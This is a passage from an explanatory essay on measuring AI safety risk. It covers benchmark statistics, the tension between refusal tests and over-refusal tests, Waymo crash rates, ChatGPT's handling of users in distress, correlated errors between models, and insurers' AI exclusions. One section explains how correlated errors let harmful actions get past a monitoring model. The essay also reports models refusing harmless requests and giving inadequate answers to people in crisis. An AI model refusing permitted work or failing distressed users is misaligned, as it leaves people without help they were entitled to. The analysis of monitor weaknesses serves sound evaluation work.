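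| Average over | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100 questions | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| All similar questions | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Nine hundred additional runs make the result for these 100 questions three times as precise, but they barely improve the estimate for new questions. An evaluator who wants to improve that estimate should write more questions.

Keller and colleagues estimate the two kinds of variation with a *generalised linear mixed model*. In a simple version, the probability p that a language model answers a question correctly satisfies

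log(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question.

The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1. Every question goes to many language models, so their combined results show how hard it is. The statistical model treats the difficulties as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates their variance from the results, which gives the variation between questions. The remaining variation is the inconsistency within each question.

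Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 frontier models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning. It produced about the same averages as simpler methods, with narrower margins of error, but required more assumptions. On a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, also compares two reasoning tasks on which the models averaged roughly 83%. Results varied more between questions about tables of penguins than between questions about logical fallacies, but were more consistent when a model repeated the same question.

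None of the three tests measures safety. On a safety test, the same two patterns would mean different chances of at least one failure in repeated use, as with the two agents that both succeed on 80% of attempts. The method can reveal such patterns without a published rate for each question. Its weak point is that it assumes a normal distribution, which a few extremely dangerous prompts may not fit.

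### What one safety score combines

Questions can also differ in what they measure, so a single scale from easy to hard is not always enough. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using answers from up to 192 language models to eight public safety tests with 5,255 prompts. Two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and two independent researchers carried out the study with the institute's support.

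Item response theory comes from human testing. The version they used gives the probability of a safe answer as

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the language model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply the prompt separates stronger from weaker models. They estimated one ability per model for each of the eight tests. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then looked for a smaller number of underlying factors that could account for the differences.

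One factor explained only 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so how often a model refuses harmful requests is almost no help in predicting whether it repeats common falsehoods.

Some of the tests reward opposite behaviour. Models that did well on two standard tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Five of the eight tests reward refusals of harmful requests, and only one is a dedicated test of needless refusal. If a developer makes a model refuse more of everything, it might gain 10 points on each of the five tests, lose 30 on the test of needless refusal, and score the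 same on the other two. An equally weighted average of all eight would then rise by 2.5 points, whether or not expected harm falls.

The study supports reporting a few separate scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three factors, but they acknowledge that they cannot cleanly decide between two and three, and they have not validated the factors' names. The factors describe how models differ from each other, not how one model's failures are spread over its users. Each model answered each prompt once, at a temperature of zero, so the data contain no failure rates for individual prompts.

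A method that works well for ranking models can discard information about harm. The researchers removed prompts on which every model had the same result, because these cannot separate the models. But a failure shared by every model adds as much expected harm as any other failure. Their shortened tests, some of which need only about ten prompts, also favor prompts that separate the models. How informative a prompt is depends on a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a safe answer. For the same a, a prompt that a model fails half the time is about 250 times as informative as one it fails once in 1,000 attempts, even if the rare failure would be the most harmful one.

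### Credibility weighting

Insurers have long had to estimate separate rates from little data. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a text for actuarial students, give the example of a driver with three accidents in five years, or 0.60 a year, in a population that averages 0.20. A premium based on 0.20 ignores the driver's record, but one based on 0.60 ignores the fact that good drivers are sometimes unlucky. The best estimate is usually somewhere in between:

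estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × population average.

Z is the *credibility* of the record, a number between 0 and 1. To find its best value, let E be the average variance of one year's result for a given driver, and V the variance of the drivers' true accident rates. With n years of data, the expected squared error of the estimate is

Z² × E/n + (1 − Z)² × V.

The part with E comes from luck in the driver's own record, and the part with V comes from treating the driver as average. The sum is smallest when

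Z = V/(V + E/n) = n/(n + k), with k = E/V.

If accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of rare events, each driver's variance equals that driver's mean, so E is 0.20. If V is 0.02, k is 10, five years of data have a credibility of one third, and the estimate is 0.33 accidents a year. After 20 years the credibility would be two thirds.

*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, explains that insurers can use the same formula for whole classes of customers. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) recommends it for studies that compare many groups, because it moves the estimates towards each other and so makes chance extremes less extreme. It moves them furthest when the true rates differ little, which is also when most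 of the apparent gaps are due to chance.

If failure rates follow a Beta distribution, as in the earlier model of repeated prompts, k equals α + β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 19, so the average group has a failure rate of 5% and k is 20. A test of 30 prompts has a credibility of 30/(30 + 20), or 0.6. A group with no failures gets an estimate of 0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 5% = 2%, and a group with three failures gets 8% instead of its observed 10%.

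Pooling groups towards their overall average can improve estimates less than using information about why the groups differ. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the language model Phi-4 on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded answers for each. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points without pooling, and pooling towards the overall average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used earlier models' success rates on the same questions and pooled more strongly between related types of task.

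The estimate for an unusual group can also be badly wrong. If a group with five test prompts has two failures, its credibility is only 0.2, and its estimated rate is 12% instead of the measured 40%. That estimate is sensible if the group is like the others, but if its users really face a rate of 40%, perhaps because they write in a dialect that the model misunderstands, pooling hides most of the danger. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review of methods, warns that random tests rarely detect harm to small groups, and lists borrowing data without erasing rare groups as an unsolved problem. An evaluator who suspects a problem in one group should test that group more, which raises its credibility.

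### A pooled estimate is also a mean input

The pooled estimate of 2% is the mean of the failure rates the group could plausibly have after a test of 30 prompts with no failures. These rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49. Putting only their mean into a non-linear harm function therefore repeats the original error. Suppose every user in the group faces the same unknown rate and holds 50 conversations.

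| For one user, over 50 conversations | Averaged over the plausible rates | Plug-in value from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance of at least 1 failure | 50.5% | 63.6% |
| Chance of at least 3 failures | 12.5% | 7.8% |

If harm begins with the third failure, the plug-in value understates the harm by more than a third. The error comes entirely from the evaluator's uncertainty about a single rate, so more testing would shrink it. The calculation does not assume that users within the group differ.

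A related error arises when an evaluator looks at many groups together. In the example with a mean rate of 5%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. The rates measured on 30 prompts per group have a standard deviation of 6.1 points, because chance adds to the spread. The pooled estimates have a standard deviation of only 3.7 points. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) contains the general result, the Ghosh–Louis theorem, that pooled estimates are on average less spread out than the true values.

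If the harm function is convex, the harm calculated from the measured rates is therefore too high on average, and the harm calculated from the pooled estimates is too low. A concave function reverses these errors. Pooling can improve the estimate for nearly every group and still leave the total harm wrong.

The remedy is to calculate harm for each plausible rate before averaging, as actuaries do with simulated futures. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the same order for test scores that are not simple averages. They draw thousands of plausible rates from the Bayesian distribution, calculate the score for each, and then summarise the results. An evaluator can calculate average harm this way for every group, multiply it by the group's exposure, and add up the results. The total still depends on the assumed distribution of rates between groups, particularly for groups with few prompts.

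### Summaries of the worst cases

A full distribution is hard to fit on the first page of a system card, but two shorter summaries keep some of the information an average loses. One is the *worst-group rate*, the highest failure rate of any group. In the two-group example it is 10%, while the mean is 1%. Pfohl and colleagues note that some researchers define fairness by worst-group performance and train models to perform as well as possible for that group.

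The worst-group rate does not reflect how large the group is or how the other groups fare. It would still be 10% if one user in a thousand were at risk instead of one in ten, although there would be only a hundredth as many failures. It also depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. If the at-risk users are spread evenly over all languages, a split by language gives 1% everywhere. Because the worst-group rate is the highest of several measured rates, chance tends to push it up, as with the 20 identical groups. Pooling the rates before choosing the highest reduces this bias.

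The average of the worst 5%, which financial analysts call *conditional value at risk*, can be calculated without naming groups. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm from language models, compares models mainly by this average. The evaluator gives each prompt a risk score and averages the highest 5% of scores. Applied to users' failure rates in the two-group example, the same calculation gives 10%, because the worst-off 5% all belong to the at-risk tenth. If only 2% of users were at risk, the worst-off 5% would include some who face no failures, and the result would be 4%.

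When results are only pass or fail, the tail average provides no information beyond the mean. If 1% of runs fail, the worst 5% of runs include all the failures, so the tail average is 20%, which is the mean multiplied by 20. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a more general case, in which the tail average is fully determined by the mean whenever imperfect results are rarer than the chosen tail. If more than 5% of runs fail, the tail average is 100% however many more fail. It becomes informative when scores vary by degree, as severities and failure rates do.

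Even then, the tail average doesn't show how the risk is distributed among the worst-off 5% of users. An average failure rate of 10% could mean that all of these users face a 10% rate, or that a fifth of them face 50% and the rest face none. Over 50 conversations, about 89% of them would have three or more failures in the first case, compared with 20% in the second. If harm begins with the third failure, two models with the same tail average can differ more than fourfold in the share of these users they harm.

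## What systems in use show

Most of the failure rates so far come from tests, in which an evaluator chooses the prompts. Once a system is in use, usage sets the weights, because every mile driven or message sent counts once. Some failures also lead to countable harm. Driverless taxis have a long record of this kind, while the record for chatbot conversations with people in distress is much thinner.

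### Injury crashes per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its *Safety Impact* page, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 183 crashes instead of the 1,024 human drivers would have had over the same distance.

This rate is the number of injury crashes divided by the miles driven. Each crash counts once, so multiplying the rate by the miles gives the exact number of injury crashes, however unevenly they are spread across streets and cities.

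The inverse measure, miles between crashes, does not have this property, and Waymo advises against it. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, or one every 513,000 miles and one every 149,000 miles. These distances average 331,000 miles. But a fleet that drives equally far in both cities has 4.33 crashes per million miles, or one every 231,000 miles. The inverse is a convex function, so averaging the distances makes driving look safer than it is.

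Averaging percentages also requires the right weights. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Weighting the five cities' percentages by miles gives 77%, but the overall reduction is 82%. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the avoided crashes, because human drivers there crash so often. If Waymo expanded mainly in places like Los Angeles, its overall percentage reduction would fall even if its cars drove as well as before.

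An injury-crash rate counts a crash once whether it bruises one person or kills three, and the federal crash reports that Waymo uses give only the worst injury in each crash. Waymo therefore publishes a separate rate for crashes with a serious injury or a death. Its cars were in about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

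Crash reductions are also smaller per trip than per mile, because robotaxis drive empty between passengers. If a robotaxi drives 60% more miles than the private car it replaces, an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile becomes a 71% reduction per trip. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but that threshold is too low. At 18% of the human crash rate, its cars could drive more than five times the miles they replace before crashes increased.

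### Which human drivers

The 82% depends on the human rate as much as on Waymo's. Waymo (2025) explains in release notes for the data that its cars drive in dense areas, where crashes are common, more than most people do. In October 2024 it began to weight the human rate by where its own cars drive, which raised the human rate for injury crashes by 29%. It also assumes, based on a federal estimate, that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and it increases the human rate to account for them.

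Both adjustments are reasonable, and the conclusion holds without them. Leaving out the correction for unreported crashes reduces the 82% to about 74%. Leaving out both adjustments reduces it to about 66%, if the effect of location has not changed since 2024.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two results cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they may both be right. An Austin official who relied on the four-city average would still have wrongly concluded that Waymo had fewer police-reportable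 crashes per mile there than human drivers.

### The closure on Route 101

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions.

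Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A count of injury crashes leaves out a car that enters a closure without injuring anyone.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so the 82% is not evidence about freeways. It is unclear from Waymo's page whether the 271.3 million miles include any freeway driving.

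Even an average that included freeways would be a poor measure of safety in construction closures. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs through a closure, about 2,700 miles in total, and injury crashes are 1,000 times as frequent there as elsewhere. The closures would then add about two crashes to the 183, and the reduction would fall from 82.1% to 81.9%. Even if no injury crashes occurred in those 2,700 miles, that would rule out only rates above about 1,100 per million miles with 95% confidence, which is more than 1,600 times Waymo's average.

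The overall rate would still give the correct total for the past, but it would be a poor forecast if the mix of driving changed. If closures made up one mile in 1,000 and the crash rates stayed the same, they would add about 180 injury crashes over the same distance. The total would double, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall to about 64%.

The regulator therefore had good reason to look at the context separately, because it had evidence that a failure recurred there after an attempted fix, and a crash there could injure people on foot. This is another example of the covariance problem, in which failures do more harm where they are more common. The evidence does not show that the ban prevents injuries overall. Some passengers will now travel with human drivers instead, and comparing the outcomes would require freeway injury rates for both human-driven and automated vehicles.

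### People in distress, per user and per message

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It gives each rate both as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so readers can convert the user rates into numbers of people.

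| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. For suicide, the user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

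A reader who sees 0.01% might think psychosis is seven times rarer than one who sees 0.07%, although both describe the same users. To see how the rates are related, suppose U users send M messages in a week, and u of the users send m messages with signs of psychosis or mania. Then

m/M = (u/U) × (m/u) ÷ (M/U).

The message rate is the user rate times the average number of messages with these signs per affected user, divided by the average number of all messages per user. With OpenAI's figures, the first average is about a seventh of the second. If users averaged 20 messages a week, affected users would average about three with these signs. Because the published rates are rounded, the true fraction could be anywhere from about a fifteenth to a quarter.

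The same share of messages can come from very different shares of users, depending on how many messages each person sends. Suppose a million users send 20 million messages and 2,000 of these, or 0.01%, show signs of psychosis. The share of users sending such messages is 0.2% if 2,000 people send one each, but 0.01% if 100 people send 20 each.

The message rate can also fall while the number of people in distress stays the same. If everyone else sends twice as many messages, the rate roughly halves. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it, so this is a practical concern.

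Even the weekly user rate doesn't determine how many people talk about suicidal plans over a year. The number could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people do so every week, to 62 million, if they are different people every week. Only records that follow users over time could narrow this range.

### From distress to harm

None of these figures is a failure rate. The 1.2 million people who write about suicide are exposed to a possible failure that would be unusually severe, but any of them may get a good answer. Estimating harm also requires the share of answers that go wrong.

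OpenAI publishes mainly relative changes in the rate of inadequate answers. It estimates that a new version of GPT-5 and other safeguards cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant answer a week, the first would leave 42,000 inadequate answers a week and the second 4,200.

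OpenAI publishes absolute rates for its tests, but these come from deliberately difficult cases, as they do in its later system cards. Progress on the tests does not reliably carry over to ordinary use.

| Subject | Inadequate answers in the test, before and after | Reduction in the test | Estimated reduction in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
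| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The labels are uncertain too. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge answers, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

If harm begins only with a person's third inadequate answer, the amount of harm depends on how inadequate answers are distributed among people as well as on their total number. Neither of OpenAI's denominators shows this distribution by itself. An evaluator would need to know how many people received one, two, and three or more inadequate answers.

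Heavy users may also face a higher failure rate per message. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Suppose 1% of answers are inadequate in the first 20 messages of a conversation and 3% after that. A 20-message conversation would then have an expected 0.2 inadequate answers and a 200-message conversation 5.6, which is 28 times as many for ten times the length. An average over all messages would give the company the right total of inadequate answers but understate the risk to someone who talks to the chatbot for hours.

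OpenAI's later update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, because a request can look harmless without the earlier context. In tests with long conversations about suicide and self-harm, "safe-response performance" improved by 50%. If this means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most two thirds before. The test cases were again difficult, and the update gives no new figures for how many users are in distress.

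### Harm that nobody counts

Field data include only detected events. For driverless cars this is a modest problem, since sensors record collisions and companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. But in June 2025, US regulators raised the threshold for reporting crashes with only property damage, and the change differed by type of crash. Waymo stopped comparing its total number of crashes with the human rate, because no human data follow the same rule. The change did not affect its injury comparison.

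A chatbot has no equivalent of a collision sensor to detect harm. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, so nobody close to her could have reported a bad answer while she was alive.

A company can search conversations for signs of distress, but rare signs are hard to measure. Suppose 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest would flag 0.019% of messages, and more than half of those would be false alarms. The problem is worse when counting users. If each user sends 20 messages a week, about 0.2% of unaffected users would have at least one message wrongly flagged that week. This is more than any user rate that OpenAI reported, so its detectors must be more accurate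 than this or work differently. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

### What would have happened otherwise

Waymo's human crash rate is an estimate of what would have happened without its cars. It accounts for location but not time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The choice of comparison drivers may matter less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

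OpenAI's figures include no such comparison for chatbots. People had suicidal thoughts before ChatGPT existed, and some of those who mention them to it may seek help as a result. If the chatbot made matters worse for 1% of the 1.2 million people and better for 2%, it would harm 12,000 and help 24,000. A count of tragedies would include only people it harmed, and the weekly figures would be the same if the percentages were reversed. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without the chatbot, or with and without a new safeguard.

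### What developers publish

Outsiders can check much of Waymo's work, because the crash reports are public and the company publishes its miles by location. After the first release in 2024, Waymo changed its methods based on what it learned from outside readers. Among other changes, it began to count injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to the injury total. Waymo still decides what to emphasise. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from the main page, citing gaps in California's records, but kept them in the downloadable files. The independent study that found a higher rate in Austin used a measure similar to police-reported crashes.

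Only OpenAI can see all ChatGPT conversations, so it decides which rates become public. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes how the company handled troubling findings about heavy users from a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The findings appeared online, and safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some employees considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not pursue the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

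## Failures that happen together and how insurers treat AI

The three Waymo cars entered the closure on Route 101 on the same day, and they all use the same driving system. The average rate of such errors would be the same if the cars had made the mistake in different cities and months. The timing does not affect the expected total either, but it can matter more than the failure rate for a non-linear function of the total.

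### A thousand deployments

Suppose a model runs in 1,000 deployments, each with a 1% chance of failing this year. The expected number of failures is 10, whether or not the failures are connected.

Now suppose the company can repair 50 failures before they cause harm, and each further failure does one unit of harm. Harm then follows the same pattern as the payout on a reinsurance layer with an attachment point of 50. If the deployments fail independently, the chance of more than 50 failures is less than one in a billion billion, so expected harm is practically zero. If they all fail together or not at all, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 failures, which would do 950 units of harm, so expected harm is 9.5 units.

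Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a shared fault that stops all 1,000 deployments, and that otherwise each one has an independent 0.9% chance of failing. Each deployment still has a 1% chance of failing.

| | Independent | Occasional shared fault | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 31.5 | 99.5 |
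| Chance of at least one failure | 99.996% | 99.99% | 1% |
| Expected number above 50 | practically 0 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

The plug-in value for harm above 50 is zero in every column, which is right for independent failures but badly wrong for the other two cases. A shared fault that accounts for only a tenth of each deployment's risk produces a tenth of the worst-case harm.

Dependence between failures can also reduce harm. If the deployments all hold the same secret, one leak is enough to expose it. That happens almost every year if the deployments fail independently, but only once in a hundred years if they always fail together.

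The expected number of failures above 50 can differ even when the correlation between failures is the same. In the case with the occasional shared fault, the correlation between any two deployments' failures is about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. If all the deployments instead share a failure rate that changes from year to year, following a Beta distribution with a mean of 1% and giving the same correlation of 0.1, the expected number of failures above 50 is about 3.7, almost four times as many as in the shared-fault case. The shared rate is close to zero in a typical year, but it can reach 10% or 20%, which would put the number of failures far above 50.

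### What copies of a model share

Copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that training produces), so a given prompt has the same failure rate on every copy. This alone does not make the copies fail together, because each copy samples its tokens separately. If 1,000 customers send unrelated prompts and the failure rate stays at 1%, the failures are close to independent.

The failures become dependent when something changes the failure rate for many copies at once. A faulty update can do this, and so can a newly discovered jailbreak, which an attacker can try on every product built on the same model. The products may add their own filters, but filters that call the same model can share its blind spots. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re identifies companies' reliance on a few model providers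 as a source of correlated losses, much like their reliance on a few cloud computing companies.

Failures can also be dependent within a single company. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line. It can pass an entire defective run before anyone notices, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims.

### Correlated errors between models

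Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge fixed claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

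p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The second term is a covariance, as in the earlier calculation with failure rate and severity. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the chance that both models are wrong is 0.5% if their errors are independent. It can be as high as 5% if the weaker model also makes every error the better one makes. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 in the models' answers, which would give 2.1%.

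Correlation between failures matters wherever one model monitors another, because a harmful action gets through only if both fail. A company that multiplied the two average failure rates would estimate a joint failure rate of 0.5%, less than a quarter of the rate when correlation is included.

Choosing a monitor from a different family of models helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their answers, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activity. The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

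Commercial models also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reported an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one careful forecaster will usually surprise others. The human figures also come from earlier research, so the questions may not have been equally hard.

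In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 failed on 1.6% of questions. Even if every model except the best got half the questions wrong, independent errors would make all 15 fail on only about six questions in a million. (A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model.)

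Better models do not necessarily reduce the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. On one set of tests, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The chance that both models are wrong is a different measure, which also depends on their accuracy.

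All of these studies used questions with known answers, so they show that shared errors are common, but not how often harmful failures coincide in real products. Two copies of one model would presumably share even more errors on the same questions than two different models do. But in use the copies receive different prompts, which makes their failures less correlated. There is no simple way to convert these figures into a correlation between failures in different deployments.

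### The exclusions

A fault shared by many of an insurer's customers can produce many claims at once. Until recently most US business policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary that drafts standard policy wording, published optional AI exclusions for use from January 2026.

The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising out of generative AI. A narrower one, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Its definition of generative AI covers any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code.

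AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for exclusions of their own, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which cites the Financial Times. The companies warned that chatbots and AI agents could expose them to billions of dollars in claims, and AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims would probably increase. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*, which describes AIG's request as more of a precaution.

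Aon, an insurance broker, made the clearest statement about correlated losses. According to The Decoder, Aon said insurers could bear a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims that arise together. *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, a Tom's Hardware article that also draws on the Financial Times, likewise identifies correlated losses as the industry's top worry.

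Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also applied to use the exclusions, and state regulators approved more than 80% of those requests, according to The Information, as cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state filing records up to the end of July, of which 2,369 were already in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. One insurer can file in dozens of states, so there are fewer insurers than filings, and a filing does not show how many policies contain the exclusion.

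Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back because a policy with a broad exclusion is harder to sell. McMullin thought those insurers might charge an additional premium instead.

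### Insurers that sell AI cover

Other insurers are selling the coverage that these exclusions remove. PYMNTS lists Munich Re and several start-ups, including Armilla and Corgi, as sellers of separate AI liability policies. Coverage limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

Armilla arranges policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation. The insurer Chaucer combines Armilla's cover with its own cyber policy but keeps the limits separate, so that AI claims do not use up the money for hacking claims. The limits are $25 million or more for AI and $10 million for cyber.

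An earlier policy from the two companies covers false outputs and *model drift*, a decline in performance over time (Insurance Journal, 2025). To show that a model has declined, the insurer needs a record of how well it performed when the policy began. An average score may be enough if the contract defines decline as a fall in that average.

The market has continued to grow. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reported that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, after a similar step by Beazley. In November, Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reported a policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf.

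A limit per customer protects the insurer from one large claim, but not from many claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a $25 million limit, and each has a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The expected total is $250 million a year, or $250,000 per policy, whether or not the claims are connected. If the claims are independent, the insurer could pay all of them in more than 99.8% of years with $500 million. If all the customers rely on one model and the claims come only from a fault that hits them all together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $25 billion, and $500 million would pay 2% of that.

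The insurer in the second case has to hold or borrow far more capital, or buy reinsurance, and must recover the cost through its premiums. Because its total losses are more spread out, it may refuse to sell at any price customers would accept, even though the expected loss is the same in both cases.

### Other reasons to refuse

Correlated loss cannot fully explain the exclusions, because they also remove cover for isolated mistakes. Rosanes explains that under ISO's broadest form, a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. An insurer that feared only simultaneous claims could keep covering such mistakes and cap its total payments for any one fault in a shared model. Such a cap would be harder to write into a policy than an exclusion, because the insurer would have to establish which claims have the same cause.

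Insurers also have little data on past losses from which to calculate a price, as Lyons points out. Allianz Commercial warns that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses also fall under cyber, directors' and general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). An insurer that does not know whether the chance of a claim is 0.1% or 5% has reason to hesitate even if every claim is independent. The uncertainty also makes losses correlated from the insurer's point of view, because if it assumes a lower rate and the true rate is 5%, it has underpriced every policy.

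Courts have also yet to decide how far insurers' AI exclusions reach. Reuters' *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025) describes muddled definitions in several filings, including one that defines AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence".

AI-related lawsuits also increased by 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. More claims raise the expected loss even if the claims are independent of each other. But about 23% of the cases were patent and copyright disputes, and a safety score does not measure the risk of either. An exclusion for generative AI is therefore weak evidence of how often a model gives harmful answers.

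Lam's explanation is mainly about price. An insurer accepts a risk in exchange for a premium, and if it couldn't exclude some risks, it might decline the customer altogether. Similarly, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced, they excluded those losses and then sold separate cyber policies. If AI follows the same course, today's exclusions will have been a step towards pricing the risk.

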